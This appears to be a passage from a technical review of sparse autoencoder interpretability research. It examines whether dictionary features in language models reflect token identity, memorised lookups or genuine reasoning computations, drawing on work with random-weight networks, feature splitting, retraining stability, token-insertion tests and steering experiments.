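Entropy also depends on whether strong activations count for more. Suppose a feature fires on "Security" 50 times with strength 10, and once on each of 50 other tokens with strength 0.1. Counting every firing equally gives an entropy of 2.65, while weighting by strength gives 0.09. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) weights by strength and includes only the passages that activate the feature most, so its values aren't comparable with those of Gerasimov and colleagues. Both versions need care with rare features, because a feature that fires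 ten times in the sample can't have an entropy above ln 10 ≈ 2.30.

A feature can have low entropy even if the token alone doesn't activate it. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, has a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. If a feature like this fires only at the equals sign in written sums, its entropy over a sample of such sums is 0, although it depends entirely on the earlier digits. A researcher can check for this by giving the model the token alone and seeing whether the feature still fires. An equals sign alone shouldn't activate the feature for 6 and 9.

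### Where to draw the line

The number of features counted as token-specific depends heavily on the cut-off chosen. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined public dictionaries for all 12 layers of GPT-2 small, with 294,912 features in total. For each feature, it took the 20 tokens with the highest activations and computed two numbers. The purity is the share of those 20 tokens that are the most frequent token. The gap is (v₁ − v₂)/v₁, where v₁ is the highest activation and v₂ is the second highest.

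In total, 7,171 features (2.4% of all features) qualified with a gap of at least 0.2 and a purity of at least 0.5. Only 148 (0.05%) qualified when the cut-offs were raised to 0.4 and 0.7 and the token also had to begin a word. Cho and colleagues give these percentages as 29.2% and 0.60% because they divide the count from all 12 layers by the number of features in one layer. At their preferred cut-offs, which lie between these two settings, requiring the token to begin a word reduces the count from 4,227 to 364, and 91% of those 364 are in the first layer.

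Requiring a gap is also odd. A perfect token detector would fire equally strongly every time its word appeared, so the gap between its two highest activations would be zero.

### Why dictionaries fill up with common tokens

In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) gave GPT-2 small every token in its vocabulary, one at a time, preceded only by the marker that begins a text. In layer 8, 76% of the features in a public dictionary responded to at least one lone token. Many of these respond to several tokens, so 76% is not the share of token-specific features. Dooms and Wilhelm estimate that 35% to 45% of the features mainly rebuild common single tokens, and that almost 70% rebuild common two-token phrases. Of the first 21 features, which they labelled by hand, nine stood for one token and four for a group of tokens, such as "weeks", "months" and "years". A minority of layer 8 features responded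 to none of the 212,000 most common sequences of up to six tokens, and those features tended to have more interesting meanings.

They attribute the pattern to the sparse autoencoder's training data. A model's activations at one position depend heavily on the last few tokens, even in later layers. When they cut the text to its last three tokens, GPT-2's activations generally stayed similar. Some short sequences are also more than a million times as common as others. Training minimises the total error over all positions, so a feature that reconstructs a very common token helps more than one for an abstract idea that seldom comes up. As expected from this explanation, the dictionary reconstructed common tokens more accurately than rare ones.

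If this is right, the dictionary has memorised the common tokens, and GPT-2 need not have memorised anything. *Beyond Token Scale*, a paper from September 2026, makes a similar criticism of sparse autoencoders that rebuild one position at a time. The criticism also applies to a newer type that encourages neighbouring positions to share features, because it still rebuilds each position separately.

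Dooms and Wilhelm's remedy is to give each token its own baseline vector. The rebuilt activation becomes

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b + \ell(t)$$

where z holds the activations of the dictionary features, W_dec holds their directions, b is a constant, and ℓ(t) is a learned vector for the current token t. Each ℓ(t) starts out as the activation that the model produces for the token alone. The features then only have to describe what the context adds.

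With the baseline vectors, the sparse autoencoders reconstructed GPT-2's activations equally well with about 25% fewer active features, and fewer than 5% of the features fired strongly on any single token. In a blind test, Dooms and Wilhelm rated 20 features from each dictionary on a scale from 1, for single tokens, to 5, for deep meaning. For the TopK type, the average rose from 1.7 to 3.0, although they warn that the sample is small. Changing the dictionary, without changing GPT-2, removed most of the features that a researcher might have counted as GPT-2's table entries.

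### Networks with random weights

Heap and colleagues tested whether a network has to learn anything before its dictionary contains features that people can explain. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and compared five versions of each. The versions differ in their weights and in their embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input:

| Version | Embeddings | Other weights |
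|---|---|---|
| Trained | trained | trained |
| Randomised except embeddings | trained | random |
| Fully randomised | random | random |
| Before training | starting values | starting values |
| Noise control | new random vector each time a token occurs | trained |

In the two randomised versions, the random numbers had the same mean and variance as the trained weights they replaced, so their overall size was realistic, unlike that of the starting values.

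For each version, Heap and colleagues trained TopK sparse autoencoders on several layers and sampled 100 features from each. A large language model read the passages that most activated each feature and wrote an explanation of it. The same model then used the explanation to judge whether highlighted tokens in other passages activated the feature. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. The random versions scored relatively low in the smallest model, Pythia-70M, and the gap narrowed in larger models. The gap in the smallest model fits an earlier result by Bricken and colleagues, who found that explanation scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one.

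Many features are explainable in the random versions, even though these have no trained processing, but almost none are in the noise control, which has trained weights. High scores therefore seem to require that a token has the same vector each time it occurs, whether or not the network has learned to use it.

A feature in layer 12 of the untrained model fires on "trainers", whether the passage is about tennis coaches, medical simulators or running shoes. In a fully randomised network, a feature in layer 20 fires on "Stark" in Starkville, Tony Stark and the name of a lighting company. By contrast, a feature in layer 8 of the trained model fires on both "Development" and "Authority" in the names of economic development bodies.

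Entropy did distinguish the versions. In the trained models it rose with depth, so features in later layers were less tied to single tokens. In the random versions it was generally lower and didn't rise with depth, and in the noise control it was high everywhere. Features from random networks tended to have worse explanations when their entropy was higher. The trained network also had some features that fired on many different tokens and still had good explanations, as features for general properties should.

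Random weights can preserve token identity for a simple reason. Suppose the input is x = Dz, where z is a list of mostly zero features and D holds their directions. Multiplying by any matrix W gives

$$Wx = (WD)z$$

which has the same sparse features in new directions. A sparse autoencoder can recover them from Wx as it could from x. A whole transformer isn't a single matrix, but in toy experiments the outputs of a small random MLP also looked sparse, sometimes more so than its inputs. Heap and colleagues leave open whether random transformers mainly preserve sparse structure or create it.

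Token-specific features alone aren't evidence of memorisation, since a network with random weights can have them without having memorised any text. They show that a layer's activations contain the identity of the current token. Both a lookup table and an algorithm need that information, because a model has to recognise LeBron James's name to recall a fact about him and recognise "36" to add it to another number.

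The experiment doesn't show that trained models lack more interesting features, and Heap and colleagues don't claim it does. It covers only one family of models, and the entropies describe only each feature's strongest activations.

### Wider dictionaries, narrower features

A larger dictionary has more features to represent the same activations, so each feature can cover less. Dooms and Wilhelm compared dictionaries of different sizes for layer 8 of GPT-2 small and counted how many tokens, each given on its own, strongly activated each feature. The smallest dictionaries were too small to include features for single tokens or small sets of tokens. Features in medium-sized dictionaries responded to several tokens, and those in the largest responded to specific tokens.

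Researchers call this feature splitting. Suppose a small dictionary has one feature for all the days of the week, with an entropy of 1.95. The dictionary can reconstruct what "Tuesday" and "Friday" have in common but not how they differ. A larger dictionary can replace that feature with seven, one per day, each with an entropy of 0. Someone who saw only the larger dictionary might conclude that the network stores each day separately, although both dictionaries describe the same network.

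A related problem, which Chanin and colleagues call absorption, can make a general feature look as if it has exceptions. Suppose one feature stands for words that begin with S and another for the word "snake". Both should fire on "snake". But the sparsity penalty is lower when fewer features fire, so training can add the S direction to the "snake" feature and stop the general one from firing on that word. The general feature then seems to follow a rule with an arbitrary exception, and the "snake" feature looks like a memorised answer for that exception, even though the network itself may represent the first letter in the same way for every word.

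More training data may not solve this. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) measured absorption in dictionaries trained on between 5 million and 500 million tokens. More data didn't consistently reduce absorption, and dictionaries trained on less data often did better than those trained on the most.

Some differences between dictionaries come from how researchers measure token-specificity. Using activations, Cho and colleagues found almost no token-specific features in LlamaScope, a public collection of dictionaries for models with 8 billion weights. They attribute this to a conversion that changed how strongly the features fire. When they instead looked for features whose decoder directions closely matched the embedding of one token, they found 2,872 across 32 layers. Each of these fired on its token at least once in a sample of text.

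Researchers can also test whether a kind of feature comes from the network by removing its directions from the activations and training a new dictionary on what remains. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) did this for dense features, which fire on more than 10% of tokens, in layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B. After the removal, new dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 features both contained far fewer dense features. Removing the directions of an equal number of other features didn't have this effect, so the dense features reflect something in the network's activations.

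The dense features also show that high entropy is a poor sign of abstract meaning. They fire on many different tokens, but some track the distance from the start of the text or the last full stop, and others promote tokens that begin with a particular letter. Neither requires much understanding of the text. The same experiment on token-specific features could show whether a wider dictionary has found separate directions for tokens or has only divided up a shared one. It wouldn't show that the network had learned those directions, since a random network would probably pass too.

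### Training the dictionary again

If a token-specific feature reflects how a network works, it should reappear when researchers train the dictionary again. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 sparse autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on the same activations from layer 7 of GPT-2, changing only the random starting weights. They counted a feature as reappearing in another dictionary if that dictionary had a feature whose direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the original's. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%.

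The unstable features more often responded to fragments of words, such as "Tro" at the start of a word. Among features with reasonably accurate automatic explanations, "substring" appeared in 39% of explanations for unstable features and 11% for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32% respectively. But some stable features also fire on a single word, so low entropy doesn't mean that a feature is specific to one training run.

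The unstable features fired less often, so Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones to make the comparison fair. Removing the unstable features still did much less harm to the rebuilt activations and to GPT-2's predictions. Training on more data reduced the instability only up to a point, and about 8% of the features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. Using a sparse autoencoder with a sparsity penalty instead of TopK made a larger difference, leaving fewer than 1% of features unstable, but the dictionary rebuilt the activations less accurately.

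An unstable feature can still reflect something real. The unstable features from different runs lay in roughly the same region of activation space, although their directions differed. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data containing 80 features in general positions and 20 confined to a plane. The sparse autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, but a feature from the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Many sets of directions describe a plane equally well, so each run can produce a different set. If a feature for one word fragment is missing from another run's dictionary, the network may still represent the fragment as a combination of other features.

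Reproducibility also distinguished trained networks from random ones. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, although automatic explanations of the features could still score highly. Retraining the dictionary is therefore a useful check on token-specific features, but the evidence comes from one small model.

The amount of training data changes individual features too. Ghosh and colleagues compared dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B with a reference trained on 500 million tokens, and counted a feature as recovered if its encoder and decoder directions both closely matched those of the same reference feature:

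| Training tokens | Recovered, BatchTopK type | Recovered, penalty type |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

Yet the dictionaries trained on 25 or 50 million tokens preserved the model's predictions almost as well as the reference did. Two dictionaries can therefore work about equally well while dividing the activations into different features, so how token-specific a feature looks can depend on the dictionary. In one weakly matched pair, the automatic explanation of the feature from a dictionary trained on 5 million tokens centres on the word "average" and the mathematics around it, but its counterpart in the reference responds to mathematical formatting and expressions in general.

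### The same layer, trained and random

Entropies from different papers are hard to compare because the papers use different models, layers, dictionaries and measures. A better experiment would compare one layer of a trained network with the same layer of a copy that has randomised weights but the original embeddings. The researcher would train dictionaries of several sizes on both layers, using the same text and several random starts, and record the smallest dictionary in which each token reliably gets a feature of its own.

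If a token gets its own feature at about the same dictionary size in both the trained network and its random copy, the feature shows only that the token's identity has reached that layer. If common tokens get their own features first in both networks, the cause is probably the imbalance that Dooms and Wilhelm describe. If a rare surname has its own feature in the trained network but not in the random copy, at a dictionary size where equally rare words have none, training must have given that name an unusually distinct representation. The network could have done this by memorising a passage that repeats the name, or by learning that the name helps predict many different texts.

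Comparing averages could miss such cases. Features in the later layers of trained networks have higher entropy on average than those in random ones, so a few hundred unusually narrow features could go unnoticed among thousands of broader ones. When Heap and colleagues varied the dictionary size for Pythia-160M, the trained and random versions kept the same order on the standard measures, but this comparison also used averages.

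Cho and colleagues looked at which tokens have their own features. In GPT-2 and other models, moderately common tokens (ranked between 1,000 and 10,000 by frequency) had disproportionately many of these features, and frequency alone didn't explain the pattern. Without a random copy for comparison, though, we can't tell whether the models learned to treat those tokens differently or whether any network with the same inputs would give the same result.

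## Testing whether a dictionary feature follows a token or a computation

Suppose a feature is active mostly on "wait" in worked solutions to mathematics problems. It could be responding to the word, or to the model reconsidering its answer, which "wait" usually introduces. Counting the tokens on which the feature fires can't separate these explanations, so a researcher has to change the text and see which one the feature follows. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested features that seemed to stand for reasoning in this way, and found none that passed all their tests. They studied reasoning text, not memorised answers, but parts of their procedure could also help to diagnose lookup.

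### Choosing features by contrast

Researchers often look for reasoning features by comparing two collections of text. Ma and colleagues compared worked solutions to hard mathematics problems, their reasoning text, with general web text. They sampled 1,000 texts from each collection, cut each text to 64 tokens, and recorded each feature's highest activation in each text. They repeated the comparison with a second reasoning collection, which covers general questions.

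They ranked the features by Cohen's d, the difference between the two average activations divided by their pooled standard deviation s:

$$d = \frac{\bar{a}_{\text{reasoning}} - \bar{a}_{\text{other}}}{s}$$

If the activations in both groups followed bell curves of equal width, a d of 0.8 would mean a random reasoning text activates the feature more strongly than a random web text 71% of the time, and a d of 0.2 would mean 56%. The 100 features with the highest d became the candidates.

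The two collections differ in much more than reasoning. Worked solutions often use words such as "wait", "but" and "let", and those about mathematics also contain more numbers and symbols. Each text is scored by the feature's highest activation, so a single "wait" can give it a high score, and a feature that detects only that word can rank near the top. The candidates also depend heavily on which reasoning text is used. For the same layer of the same Gemma 3 model, the lists of 100 candidates from the two reasoning collections had only 11 to 32 features in common. A feature for reasoning in general should appear on both lists.

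Narrowing the contrast may only replace one confound with another. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) compares high-reward reasoning with low-reward reasoning, so both sides contain reasoning. As the title indicates, they can still differ in whether the solution is complete.

### Why a sparsity penalty favours the cue

Ma and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect features for words. They model the activation vector of a reasoning text as

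$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

The direction v₁ stands for a cue, such as the word "wait", which has the same strength a in every reasoning text. The vector g stands for everything that varies between reasoning texts. It is a random mixture of k − 1 other directions, and its average squared length is 1. The dictionary has one feature for each of the k directions, so it could rebuild h perfectly if there were no penalty.

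With a sparsity penalty of strength λ, the best code moves every coefficient towards zero by λ/2 and sets any coefficient smaller than that to zero. The cue keeps a − λ/2. The varying part has its strength divided among k − 1 directions, with a typical coefficient of b/√(k − 1), and most of these fall below the cut-off when k is large. The share of its squared size that survives is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

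With a = b = 1 and λ = 0.2, the cue's coefficient is 0.9, however many other directions there are. An exact calculation puts the varying part's share at about 59% with 10 directions, 15% with 100 and 0.04% with 900. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for dictionaries that keep only the K largest entries.

The theorem is about the number of directions something occupies, and it is linked to words only by the assumption that the cue has one direction and the reasoning has many. But some parts of an algorithm could also have a single stable direction. If a network represented a carry of 0 or 1 that way, the same argument would imply that a dictionary keeps it. The theorem also takes the dictionary as given and doesn't cover how training finds it. The researchers offer the theorem as motivation for their experiments, and it supports little more than that.

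### Inserting a feature's favourite words

To test whether words alone activate a candidate feature, the researchers inserted a few of the tokens on which it was most active into ordinary text. They did this in eight ways, such as putting three tokens at the start, replacing random words, or adding a common two-word phrase. They classified each feature by the largest shift in its activation that any of the eight produced, again measured by Cohen's d.

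The main experiments covered seven combinations of model and layer, each with both reasoning collections, which makes 14 configurations:

| Class | Shift in activation (d) | Share of candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | 0.8 or more | 23–66% |
| Partially token-driven | 0.5 to 0.8 | 6–16% |
| Weakly token-driven | 0.2 to 0.5 | 14–25% |
| Context-dependent | below 0.2, or not significant | 10–55% |

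The paper's headline figure is that injected tokens activate 45% to 90% of candidates. This figure adds the first three rows together, so it includes some small shifts. The paper also reports eight more configurations, with three more models and two other ways of ranking features, for a total of 22 configurations. The combined share in those eight ranged from 43% to 96%. But in the two Gemma 2 models, at most 8% of the candidates were token-driven in the strong sense. There is good evidence that most candidates respond to inserted words, but how strongly they respond varies a lot between models.

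The inserted words also don't fully reproduce the effect of reasoning text. In one layer of Gemma-3-12B, they raised the candidates' average activation from 417 to 550, close to the 558 for reasoning text, but raised the median only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 for reasoning text. In the same layer, putting the tokens at the start of the text worked best for about 70% of the features, so the words seldom needed a natural context. However, the comparison text had nothing inserted, so some features might have activated only because three words were out of place. Inserting three unrelated words would show how often that happens.

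### Counterexamples and paraphrases

For the context-dependent features, Ma and colleagues used a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to search for counterexamples. Given texts that activated a feature, the model proposed a pattern that the feature might detect. It then wrote texts that contain the pattern but no reasoning, and paraphrases of the feature's top reasoning texts that keep the meaning but avoid the pattern. A text without reasoning counted as a counterexample if it produced more than half of the feature's highest activation on reasoning text, and a paraphrase counted if it produced less than 5% of that activation. The search stopped after three counterexamples of each kind or ten rounds.

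They ran this test on up to 20 features from each configuration. None of the 248 features from the main configurations or the 126 from the other eight passed.

One of these features, from Gemma-3-4B, was active on a text about how many stickers Jane has left after giving away 4 of her 7. It was also active on a text about stocking a break room with coffee, written with "I", "first", "next" and adverbs such as "thoroughly". It was inactive on a paraphrase of the sticker text that subtracts 4 from 7 without those words. This feature follows a style of writing, not the subtraction.

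Other cases are less convincing. One text that counted as non-reasoning explains how to pack china, first wrapping the plates separately and then the cups, but planning a series of steps is arguably a kind of reasoning. Some paraphrases also remove the reasoning. A passage in which the writer considers what to say about recent AI research became a plain statement that generative AI is advancing rapidly, and a feature for deliberation should not activate on that statement. Gemini both wrote the test cases and made the final classification, so the result depends partly on what Gemini classifies as reasoning.

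A score of zero out of 374 could also mean that no feature can pass the test. It would help to run the same procedure on a component that other experiments have already shown to take part in a general computation, and see whether it passes.

### A token feature can serve an algorithm

For Ma and colleagues, a genuine reasoning feature must be active on reasoning, inactive on other text with the same phrases, and stable when someone rewords the reasoning. That is a reasonable standard for calling one feature "reasoning", but a feature can fail it and still be part of an algorithm. For example, Gould and colleagues' successor heads use features for final digits to turn "February" into "March". Inserting "February" into a recipe would probably activate the feature for 2, which would make it token-driven even though the head needs it to find the next month.

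Cho and colleagues tested whether models depend on features for single tokens by deleting them one at a time. In 178 of 208 layers, across seven combinations of model and dictionary, deleting such a feature lowered the logit of its token significantly more than deleting comparable features did. Numbers were among the most affected, with the logit changing by more than 0.1 for 58% of number features, compared with 13% for proper nouns. Deletions in early layers mainly disrupted later layers, while those in late layers changed the output directly. These results show that token features matter to the model, but they cover only the logit of the feature's own token. To find out whether the "36" feature helps the model compute 36 + 59, we would need to measure how deleting it changes the logit of the answer, "95".

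Testing features one at a time can also miss a computation that many features carry out together. The successor heads use ten digit features, and none of them tracks incrementing by itself. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't rule out reasoning spread over many features. One alternative is to study whole steps of reasoning. *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (2026) builds features for these steps, and a classifier that used them predicted whether a step was correct with at least 10% higher accuracy than always choosing the more common answer. The features therefore contain information about correctness, but *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) points out that features that are useful in a classifier don't necessarily reveal what the original model computes.

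A feature that stays active when a question is reworded can also be mistaken for part of a general algorithm. For example, a feature that links France to Paris could be active for every phrasing of the question and still be an entry in a lookup table. Stability under paraphrase shows that a feature follows the meaning of a text, but a model can look up memorised answers by meaning too.

### Steering

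Another way to test a feature is to add its direction to the activations while the model writes, which researchers call steering. Ma and colleagues did this with the top three candidates in one layer of Gemma-3-12B, at twice the highest activation they had seen on reasoning text:

| Feature steered | Competition mathematics (AIME) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 37.9% |
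| 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

Two of the three features did serious damage, although the paper's abstract describes these changes as minimal. GPQA questions have four options, so 13.6% is well below the 25% expected from guessing, and the model may often have failed to give a usable answer. Steering this strong could disrupt a model whatever the feature represents. The experiment tested only three features at one strength, so it provides little evidence about whether the features help with reasoning.

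Other researchers have improved performance by steering. Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, report that amplifying their reasoning features raised benchmark scores by 2.2% and lengthened the reasoning by 20.5%, and that the features are present only in models with reasoning abilities. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) reports that steering models towards a different strategy improved performance by 7 percentage points.

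These gains could come from features that represent words. Both methods use vocabulary to choose features. Galichin and colleagues look for features that are active around words associated with reasoning, and the other method starts from features that raise the logits of keywords for a strategy. A feature that makes a model write "wait" more often could improve its answers by prompting it to check its work. Other parts of the network would do the checking, using abilities the model already had.

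### Where "wait" comes from

Tracing what activates a feature and what it affects helps show what the feature does. In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) traced features for hesitation words in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on examples of reasoning. They used transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but learn to reproduce an MLP layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing activations. Their transcoders learned only the difference between the two models' MLP layers, so each feature represents something that the reasoning training changed.

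In one example, after the model correctly worked out that the answer to a competition problem was 70, its most likely next token was "Wait". The researchers traced this prediction back to two main groups of features, one that promotes hesitation words and one that is active on the prompt's formatting. They found no meaningful contribution from the "70" and no features that checked the answer or represented doubt about it.

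A search of all 229,000 features then found about 5,600 members of the two groups. Removing them cut the rate of "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 per 1,000 tokens and more than halved the length of the responses. Accuracy stayed the same on three of four benchmarks and fell from 26% to 20% on the fourth. Adding the same features to a version of the model that almost never hesitated raised its rate of "wait" to 8.2 per 1,000 tokens. Changing 50,000 random features had smaller effects.

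This is better evidence than a list of activating texts, because it covers both the causes and the effects of the features. It supports the suspicion that a feature can produce the language of checking without the model checking anything. But the features cover only what changed in the MLP layers, and the attention layers changed too. The original model may also have been able to check answers already. The drop on the fourth benchmark suggests that some of the hesitation was useful.

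### Changing the numbers instead of the words

Ma and colleagues' paraphrases change the wording of a problem, but a test for lookup should mostly keep the wording and change the problem itself. If Jane starts with 8 stickers and the rest of the text stays the same, a feature that takes part in the subtraction should change, or pass on something different, while a feature for writing style should not. A researcher can then patch in the feature's activation from another problem and check whether the answer changes in the way a rule predicts.

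In *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein ran a related experiment, copying features between runs in which small Pythia models wrote out their reasoning and runs in which they didn't. But copying between two versions of the same problem may just transfer the finished answer, as it could have in Naganna and colleagues' experiment. Baeumel and colleagues avoided this by copying from a different problem, which can produce a mixed answer that belongs to neither problem.

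The feature's effect on the answer also has to hold in new contexts, so researchers have to measure it separately in each one instead of only checking that the feature is active. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) looked for features that are active just before the answer in at least four of six languages. Many of the most consistent ones mark the punctuation between the reasoning and the answer, and another marks the verb that introduces the answer, such as "is" in English or "ist" in German. These features are general, but nothing suggests that they calculate anything. In *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026), a study of spatial reasoning, languages shared far fewer features when the researchers ranked them by their contribution to the prediction instead of by how often they were active.

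If a feature is a table entry for 36 + 59, changing it should affect only the answer to that sum. If it is an entry for the last digits 6 and 9, like the one in Claude 3.5 Haiku, changing it should affect the last digit of every sum with those digits, including sums the model never saw in training.

Like other components, features can have backups. When Cho and colleagues deleted single-token features from dictionaries for two Llama-based models, the token's rank in the same layer stayed within about twice its original value for 96% to 98% of features, compared with 62% to 71% for the Gemma 2 models. Some of that difference may come from the models, but features for the same token also had different effects in two dictionaries for the same Gemma model. Before concluding that an answer doesn't depend on a feature, a researcher should remove it together with similar features and repeat the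 test with a second dictionary.
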